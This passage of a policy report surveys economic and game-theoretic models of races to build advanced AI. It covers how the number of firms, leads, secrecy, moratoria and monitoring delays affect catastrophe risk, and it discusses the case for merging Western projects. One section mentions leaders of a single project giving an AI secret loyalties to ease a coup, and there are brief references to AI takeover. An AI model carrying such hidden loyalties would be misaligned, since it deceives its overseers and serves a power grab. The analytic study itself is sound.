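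They kept the uniform distribution, and it partly accounts for one of their most encouraging results, that firms become more willing to sign as competitors are added because the race becomes more dangerous. In their example, the highest acceptable w rises from 0.42 with two firms to 0.67 with five. If capabilities are exponential with the same mean, it rises only from 0.41 to 0.53, and under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 it rises from 0.58 to 0.61. The highest acceptable w still rises in these cases because each firm's own chance of winning falls as others join, which makes a share in someone else's prize more attractive. But having many competitors is a much weaker argument for the clause if capabilities are skewed.

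### A certain winner

The model is least realistic about ties. If Δ is zero, the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain, even if the rivals hardly mind losing to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026, so the model implies that neither would have taken any precautions. Yet Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards against misuse.

The prediction is so extreme because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

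exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With m = 10, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73% of the time. With m = 2 it wins only 55% of the time, so cutting corners gains it little. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into Armstrong and colleagues'.

Solving this version for two tied states gives each a safety of 2/(me), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22 when m is 10 and reaches the maximum when m is 2. A tie at the top is therefore very dangerous only if small differences in capability reliably decide who wins.

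Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes the race safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. When information is public, some states learn that they are too far behind to bother racing, while others learn that they are close enough to win by cutting corners. The second effect is larger only when the race is very decisive.

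Emery-Xu and colleagues kept capabilities uniform "for simplicity and without much loss of generality". This is more reasonable for them than for Armstrong and colleagues, because their model has only two states and the distribution matters most for the effect of adding teams. But the distribution still affects the level of risk, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the calculations above for two teams with public information and a certain winner.

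### Danger from the losers

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is true by definition, since a team that built a disastrous AI first would have won the race. But another team could also cause a disaster later, or while testing a less advanced system.

The runner-up's recklessness would then matter a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in the public case with a certain winner, the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. At e = 0.5 the runner-up is half as careful as the leader, and at e = 1 it takes no precautions. This has no effect in the original model because the runner-up never finishes.

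When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, both states became less careful. Each state alone bears the disadvantage of its own precautions, but the other state now shares more of the benefit. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state's safety is 45% lower than if only the winner's counted, unless it was already at the maximum.

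This change is also the most likely to make the number of projects important again. If each of 70 small projects had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 50%, no matter how far ahead the leader was. So whether small projects matter depends on whether they could build something dangerous enough to cause a disaster without winning the race.

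### The price of safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that complete safety reduces every team's capability by the same fixed amount. If that reduction were k units instead of one, the leader's safety would be Δ/(ke). Halving k would then double the leader's safety, up to the maximum, but would not make two tied teams any safer.

Making safety easier to achieve may help even less than this. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers make a safety breakthrough and share it with every company. The AI systems deployed several years later could still be just as risky as before if companies used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems instead of safer ones. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't have that choice because their capability is fixed.

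A project's size may also affect how much it must give up to be safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that use compute for both safety and performance. Whether cheaper compute makes AI safer depends on which of the two improves faster as compute grows. A large project could be both ahead and more careful if safety improves faster, but extra compute could make the race more dangerous if performance does.

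According to the same paper, when safety requires giving up a lot of performance, a government should subsidise the developer that is more productive at performance research. This agrees with the formula Δ/e, since helping the stronger project widens the lead. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety can often backfire. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that would happen if the subsidy brought a follower closer to the leader.

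### A single choice and independent abilities

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it later, which rules out any agreement that depends on watching what the other side does. A real project could start carelessly and slow down when it saw signs of danger, or speed up when a rival came close. Unlike the original model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment or pause completely.

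The model also draws each team's capability independently, although real projects copy one another's ideas, hire one another's staff and rent the same chips. Progress that lifts every project by the same amount doesn't change the risk in the public case, because it leaves the lead unchanged. But copying also makes projects more alike. If it halved every difference in capability between two teams, the risk at e = 1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 in the uniform case and from 0.57 to 0.75 in the exponential case. Even if the number of projects stayed fixed, a change in how quickly ideas spread could therefore affect the risk as much as adding several competitors does in the original model.

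## Models of how many projects compete, and the case for merging them

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model starts with a fixed capability and chooses only how careful to be. Newer economic models let projects decide how to divide their resources, how fast to work or when to release a system. These models differ on whether extra projects make the race more dangerous, and nearly all assume the projects are the same size.

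### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

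*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work, describes two opposing effects of adding rivals. A little extra speed becomes less likely to decide who wins, which weakens the incentive to race. But a firm bears the consequences of its own recklessness only if it finishes first, and that becomes less likely too, so it has less reason to be careful. On balance, both the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe rise.

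A simplified version of the model, written for this comparison and not taken from the paper, makes the reasoning easier to follow. A firm with resources r spends a share a of them on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of finishing in any short period is proportional to ar, and if it finishes first, it causes a catastrophe with probability a. A safe winner gets a prize V, a catastrophe costs every firm L, and firms discount the future. The firm does best by choosing

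a = (V − U) ÷ 2(V + L),

where U is its expected payoff from the race. Finishing sooner means giving up U, so a firm with good prospects takes fewer risks.

Suppose a catastrophe is as bad for each firm as winning is good, firms discount the future at 5% a year, and the industry would take two years on average to reach AGI if it spent all its resources on speed. The probability that the first AGI causes a catastrophe is then 14.5% if one firm has all the resources, 22% if two firms share them equally, 25% with three and 29% with ten. Most of the increase comes from the first few competitors.

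### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from AGI below that size, but above it they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

In the simplified version, the critical size is 2 + V/L, which is three firms if the loss from a catastrophe equals the value of the prize and 2.1 if the loss is ten times as large, so a third competitor could be enough to make the race a losing one. With ten firms and the numbers above, each firm expects to lose 16% of the value of the prize by racing. It would lose 21% if it dropped out while the other nine carried on, and nothing if all ten stopped.

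Greater danger might not discourage them either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites research by Growiec and Prettner in which people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. In the simplified version, this happens because a faster race brings its outcome closer, so firms discount that outcome less. Firms that expect to gain then have more to lose from a reckless win and become more careful, while firms that expect a loss become less careful.

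Doubling every firm's resources has a small effect with these numbers. It lowers the risk from 22.1% to 21.4% with two firms, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 29.1% to 29.9% with ten.

### A few giants and many small firms

Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita solved for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all firms have the same resources and make the same choice. Their solution doesn't cover cases where a few firms are much larger than the rest. The simplified version works for unequal firms, and the table shows its results for the examples from the start of the report, along with a monopoly and two equal firms.

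| Shares of the total (%) | Concentration index | Gap between first and second (percentage points) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 29.1 |
| Five of 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Two of 40, eight of 2.5 | 3,250 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 44, 44, 4, 4, 4 | 3,920 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 4,150 | 40 | 24.3 |
| Two of 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 22.1 |
| One of 100 | 10,000 | none | 14.5 |

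Two giants and eight small firms are about as dangerous as three equal firms, and clearly safer than ten equal ones. The concentration index predicts the risk well. The gap between first and second place hardly matters, since the field with a clear leader has almost the same risk as the field with a tie at the top. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a tie would make disaster certain.

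The models differ because luck plays a large part in this one. A firm with slightly more resources is only slightly more likely to finish first. Larger firms win more often, and their better prospects make them more careful. Both effects grow roughly in proportion to a firm's share, which is why the sum of squared shares works so well.

In the model's field with two giants and eight small firms, the small firms have 20% of the resources but cause 26% of the expected catastrophes, because they spend 29% of their resources on speed, while the giants spend 24%. This assumes that a small firm could build AGI, but more slowly than a giant. If AGI requires more compute than a small firm can get, only the giants add to the risk.

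### Why two rivals might be the worst number

One of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are more dangerous than one, but that adding more usually makes them more careful.

In this model, players choose how few restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point the technology causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted version. A player that is more cautious than its rivals therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up with the same restrictions.

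Let g be the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe, and m the degree to which the most powerful technology wins. If risk rises steadily as players remove restrictions, the chance of catastrophe with n players is

1 ÷ [1 + n²(1 + g/n) ÷ ((n − 1)mg)].

With g = 0.1 and m = 30, it is 42% for two players, 32% for five and 21% for ten. With m = 3, it falls from 7% for two players to 3% for ten.

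In Polborn's model, each player suffers the full harm of a catastrophe no matter who wins, so extra rivals don't reduce the harm to each player. They only make it less likely that removing one more restriction will win the contest. Newcomers also don't divide a fixed pool of resources. The disagreement therefore depends partly on where a new project gets its resources. Polborn's assumptions fit better if it brings its own money and chips, and the later model fits better if it takes staff and chips from existing projects.

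The result holds only if no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe, and it describes the safest of several possible equilibria. Complete recklessness is also an equilibrium for any number of players, because a player gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if everyone else has removed all of theirs.

The players in the model may value winning differently, and the one that values it most sets the level of risk for all. So a single reckless newcomer could undo the benefit of having more competitors. But the model assumes that every player can make its technology as powerful as anyone else's by dropping restrictions, so it is of little use for judging a small project that couldn't match the leaders however reckless it was.

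### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan built a numerical model of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory puts 5% of its compute into safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

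Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also means spending longer with dangerous systems at each level. Gan combines the two effects into the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. (A total hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^−H.) A laboratory slows down as long as the value of a month exceeds what it loses from the delay.

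When laboratories delay under a common rule, they all arrive together, so their chances of winning the prize don't change. They lose only by waiting longer for their profits, a loss Gan sets at 0.25% a month.

A laboratory acting alone faces two further pressures. When one of three laboratories speeds up, the industry's hazard rises by only a third as much as if all three did, but that laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival. It ignores the harm to its rivals. Speed also takes some of the others' chance of winning. Together these raise the bar for accepting another month of delay to

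Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two pressures is at work.

| Case | Bar for one more month of delay (%) | Compute for capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe (%) |
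|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The risk under a common rule falls further, to about 4%, if every laboratory also puts 25% of its compute into safety.

The race is much slower when only one of the two pressures, the contest or the ignored hazard, is present. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the ignored hazard closes only 39%, for an average of 65%.

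The racing row consists mostly of assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories devote half of their compute to capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is plausible but not based on data from real competition. The prize's share of one half and the doubling of compute every six months are also assumptions. The common-rule row is an output of the model, though it depends on the same inputs.

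The results depend considerably on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts capability research almost to nothing for years. With a starting risk of 75%, a common rule that may delay AGI by no more than 12 months lowers the risk only to 47%.

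Fewer laboratories race more slowly in this model. With two, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81%. Gan gives every new laboratory as much compute as the existing ones, so these figures apply to adding another large laboratory. A small project would affect the leaders' race for the prize much less. With κ at Gan's value, a laboratory that arrives three years late has about a fifteenth of a leader's odds of winning. The model doesn't show how much danger such a project would add.

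### Why full openness stops the race

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings at once. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival at AGI and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so it would have to weigh the whole danger against the gain from speed. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

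Partial openness could be worse than secrecy, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, copying makes the race more dangerous if it narrows the lead without removing the prize. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research would bring back some of the racing, and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for the damage and withdraws it. Testing catches only some unsafe systems. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market, but its rival learns from what happens because the two systems may share flaws.

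The next table shows two cases in which the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. An unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns in a period, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Payoffs are in units of one period's profit from a safe system.

| Chance of being unsafe | Unsafe systems that tests catch | Both release now | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases |
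|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 90% | 0.145 | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| 64% | 72% | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.072 |

With good tests and a 57% risk, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. The result is a race to the bottom, since both would earn more if both waited. With weaker tests and a 64% risk, each firm does better by waiting and would like the other to release first, although both would earn more if both released.

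Choi and colleagues found that a larger first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom more likely. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the problem changes from racing to excessive waiting. Once the risk is high enough, waiting maximizes the firms' joint profits and is no longer excessive. More similar systems can make either problem worse.

The argument for waiting depends on developers being able to withdraw an unsafe system, since nobody can learn from a rival's mistake that destroys everyone. It therefore applies more to ordinary accidents and misuse than to loss of control over AGI. It also leaves out differences in firm size. A small firm with little money to lose in a lawsuit might release first and let larger firms learn from the result, but a model of identical firms can't show how often this would happen.

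### Would a merger make the race safer?

The case for reducing the number of competitors comes most directly from the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of firms and then support those that remain, so they have enough resources for both safety and speed. The limit would need to come first, because support makes AGI more dangerous when there are too many firms. The economists also see merit in a cautious public project, which could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

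The effect of a merger depends greatly on which projects merge. In the simplified version of their model, merging the eight small firms into one lowers the risk only from 25.5% to 24.6%, although it removes seven of the ten competitors. Merging the two giants instead lowers it to 21.2%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a merger helps only if it widens the lead. Merging all the American developers would replace a tie at the top with a lead of about three months over Moonshot. If complete safety takes a year and the enmity towards Moonshot is 1, the leader's safety would rise from zero to 0.25.

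*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers many effects of a merger that these models leave out. It defines merging as either combining the Western projects or closing all but the leading one, with substantial US government involvement. Forethought's best guess is that this would be harmful overall, though it stresses that it is very unsure.

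A single project would have no Western rivals to race. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and because regulation could slow separate projects down. Competition also gives projects incentives to find faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merger would remove these useful incentives as well as the harmful ones.

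### The lead over China

Pooling American compute could lengthen the lead over China, which would give the United States more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. The five largest developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. That difference amounts to nearly five months of lead, by the formula used earlier to turn compute into months.

But China might respond by merging its own projects, as Forethought points out. A project with two-thirds of Chinese compute would have about four times as much as DeepSeek, a gain of a little over five months by the same formula. The two gains would roughly cancel out, so this estimate gives little reason to expect a merger to produce a lasting lead.

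A merged project could also progress more slowly than expected from its compute, because of bureaucracy or because fewer groups would be trying different ideas. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

### Several projects are only as secure as the weakest

The best argument for merging is that it gives thieves fewer targets. A thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one laboratory, and each extra project employs more people who could leak its secrets. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of losing a model, the chance that at least one would be lost would be 41%. Merging them would therefore reduce the risk unless the single project were more than about four times as likely to lose its model as each of the five.

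Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project would also have many buildings and employees to protect. Forethought suggests the government could instead require strong security at every laboratory, but critics doubt the government would be willing or able to.

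The weakest-link objection applies mainly to projects near the lead. A model stolen from a laboratory six months behind is six months out of date, and most small projects have nothing a rival state would want. Closing them would add little security, so the objection supports better protection for the few leading projects at least as strongly as it supports a merger.

Critics similarly argue that each extra project adds another chance of a disastrous accident. This argument is serious if the projects make different mistakes, but extra projects add less danger if their systems share the same flaws, as they do to some degree in Choi and colleagues' model.

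### Who would control a single project

Forethought's main objection to merging is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government. Its leaders could more easily give an AI secret loyalties, which would make a coup easier.

A merger could come with safeguards. For example, one project might train the underlying model and test it for catastrophic risks, while several companies adapt it and sell access. Forethought considers such arrangements fragile because the project could abandon them once it has enough power, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers.

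The strength of this objection depends on how likely people are to keep control of AI, since concentrated human power is a danger only if they do. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in AI taking over has good reason to accept more concentration of power in return for less racing, provided the people running the merged project would use the extra time for safety. Some critics who favour a single project in principle oppose one for now because they distrust the people a government would put in charge.

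Gan's model suggests that a merger may not be necessary to stop the race, because three laboratories under a common rule would have the same reason to slow down as a single laboratory, and the same 6% risk. However, the rule would have to bind all three. If one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Each laboratory would also gain by speeding up in secret while the others complied. The case for merging is therefore stronger if nobody can check whether separate projects are following the rule.

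## Models of a leader and a follower

Most of the models in the previous section treat projects as equals, so we can learn little from them about how two projects behave when both know that one is ahead. A lead gives the leader time to be careful. It may also push the follower to take risks, since a careful follower will probably lose.

### Patent races

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s by modelling firms racing for a patent. In the models of Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues (1983) and of Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987), each firm could watch its rival's progress and respond to it. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg co-wrote, the main subjects of this work were pre-emption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of followers.

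Whether a follower should stay in a race depends on how far behind it is and whether a breakthrough could put it in front. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 5. If progress is steady, a distant follower cannot catch a leader that keeps working, so it does better to drop out, and the leader can then relax. A follower just behind the leader has a real chance of winning, so it will compete hard. But if a distant follower has a 10% chance of a breakthrough that puts it in front, its expected prize is 10, which is more than the cost of 5, so it should stay in.

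In a race to build AGI, a follower that cuts corners endangers the leader too, because a catastrophe would harm both, whereas the loser of a patent race harms only itself, by wasting its research budget. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a project may therefore hurry to finish before a careless rival causes a disaster, a motive absent from patent races.

### A moratorium between unequal states

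Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses is completely safe. If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure the researchers drew from surveys of AI experts. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

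where Δ is its lead and σ measures how much luck matters. This is the formula that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used, with σ equal to 1/m. Racing while the other state pauses is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of lead.

With σ = 1, luck matters so much that racing hardly helps. A state that races alone from a tie raises its chance of winning from 50% to 53.7%. When the lead is 2, racing alone raises the leader's chance from 88.1% to 89.6%, or the follower's from 11.9% to 13.6%. These gains are too small to justify a 15% risk of a state ruining its own victory, so in the model both states pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

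Roussel and colleagues' own examples use σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, values that make racing much more tempting. At σ = 0.1, racing alone from a tie raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let winning safely be worth 1, losing safely 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state also prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

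If its rival races, it prefers to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with q, so the follower always needs a greater fear of catastrophe than the leader does to pause. A moratorium is a Nash equilibrium only if C reaches the follower's threshold in the first formula. The table shows the results of the two formulas for σ = 0.1 and W = 1.

| Lead | C at which both can pause | C at which both must pause | Risk if C = 1 | Risk if C = 3 | Risk if C = 5 |
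|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 15% | 0 or 15% | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 15% | 0 or 15% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |

Where the table shows "0 or 15%", a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.9. It wins 18% of the time, and 15% of those victories end in catastrophe, which gives the risk of 2.7%.

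A lead therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach but less dependent on trust. If C is 3, two tied states that trust each other can remove the risk entirely. If one state leads by 0.3, they can't, because the follower would break any agreement, but they avoid the 15% risk of a joint race.

A moratorium is easier when victory is less valuable or luck plays a larger role. Reducing W to 0.7 or doubling σ to 0.2 roughly halves the lowest C at which tied states can pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.

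The word "moratorium" is a little misleading, because in the model it means slow and fully careful development. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins the prize. A real ban would deny the prize to both, and a leader that expected to win might object to it much more strongly.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have opened since 2023. These are good evidence of growing concern, but none of them measures C, which compares that concern with the value of winning.

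### Letting the follower catch up

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds safety research. The follower's capability adds no danger. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

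The firms might both race forever, or they might pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research once they reach its limit. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", a constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing rate does.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The faster growth that both firms get from racing is worth more to them than the danger costs.
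- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model because the firms give up less growth when they slow down to match it.

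In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms race until they reach the limit set by safety research, then advance only as fast as that research does. If they are slightly beyond the limit, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are far beyond it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting and the pause would not remove the danger soon enough.

When one firm is ahead, the follower always races. The leader may race a little further, but then it slows down or pauses until the follower draws level, and from then on they behave as tied firms do. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival will cooperate. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead.

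In one case in the paper, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safety limit, and the follower has 0.10. The leader slows to half speed, and the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader does better by slowing only if the follower then slows too, so its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. Against a follower that would race forever, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows until the two are level and then races, but 0.3448 if it races from the start.

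In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader uses its lead to take more safety precautions and still finishes first. The results differ because that race has a single winner, while these two firms both keep earning profits.

Cheating is more attractive when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose each firm releases its models after a fixed delay, and its rival can see only the released ones. A cheater can then race in secret until the delay ends, when its rival notices and starts racing too. If the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough.

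How long a rival can take to react to cheating before restraint breaks down depends heavily on the danger. Under the paper's formula, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety limit, the longest tolerable delay is 0.61 units of time. By the time its rival reacted, a cheater that had raced for that long would be earning 84% more than if it had kept pace. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest tolerable delay is only 0.09 units. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle when the danger is moderate, because the threat of a race deters less. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, restraint survives any delay.

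The paper suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each company, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. This part of the analysis has the firms start from equal positions, so it does not show whether a follower would believe such reports about a leader it can't match.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can't restart development once they stop. In the model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. They can still sell what they have built.

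A leader develops its technology further when it has a close rival. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete over how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. A leader whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of 0.51, whereas two tied firms continue to 0.59. If profits depend steeply on who is ahead, one of two firms that start out tied may stop early and let the other carry on. The other then has less reason to go much further.

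All this assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the news takes too long, both may race until a disaster happens. Firms that trust each other to respond can avoid this even with a long delay. In the paper's numerical example, a race causes a disaster after one unit of time on average, but racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average.

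This changes a great deal if each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. Both might still agree to stop at once, because disaster is so likely otherwise. But if the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because a willing rival would then follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse.

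### When capabilities are secret

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', a state that knows only its own capability is more careful the stronger it is. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.9 and the higher score always wins. If capabilities are secret, a state with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.42, whatever its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, it chooses 0.67 against a rival at 0.2 but only 0.11 against a rival at 0.7. Publicity therefore increases safety when the gap in capability is large and reduces it when the gap is small.

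Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four episodes from the Cold War and after:

- In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that America was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.
- The Soviet satellite Sputnik showed in October 1957 that the two countries were close in space technology. The United States gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later.
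- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own.
- Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not tried. Everyone can see how far behind the existing powers they would start.

The missile case best supports the idea that a state takes risks when it thinks it is behind, even if that belief is false. But the four cases are weak evidence for the model as a whole. Building missiles quickly is not the same as neglecting safety, and countries also stay out of the nuclear race because they fear retaliation or want help with civilian nuclear power.

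### When a follower gambles

Stafford and colleagues offer the strongest case against the view that a larger lead is always safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can't cause a disaster.

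A simplified version of the follower's choice shows when it will gamble. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the follower acts. The follower can make one attempt with a crude system, which causes a disaster with probability d, wins with probability w and otherwise does nothing. If a disaster costs the follower 1 and losing costs it e, its enmity, the attempt is worthwhile when

e × (d + w) > d.

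With a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the follower gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 2%, its enmity has to be above 0.83. A follower with no chance of winning never gambles, as long as it considers a disaster worse than defeat.

Stafford and colleagues found that a condition of the same form holds in the full model for a wide range of cases. A gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity, multiplied by the chance that a crude system either wins or causes a disaster, is above a threshold. Below that threshold, the follower holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. Below a lower threshold, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

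A tie can be safer than one side leading because knowledge makes the technology safer to use. A follower that catches up can get the same performance from a system it understands better, instead of relying on a crude one. The leader then doesn't have to hurry to finish before the follower causes an accident.

So the danger is greatest when the follower is far enough behind to be desperate but still able to build something that might work. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull away, but warn against relying on either. Reducing enmity is a better option because it never increases the risk in their model.

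Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is of intermediate size.

Progress on safety can also bring a cautious follower back into the race. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the follower holds back if the most powerful version it can build has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, the leader holds back as well. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would lead both to deploy and raise the total risk, although a much larger reduction would make everyone safer.

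These results come from a preliminary draft and describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, but real states might settle on a worse one. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show exactly how large a gap has to be before the follower gives up.

### A few developers with many rivals

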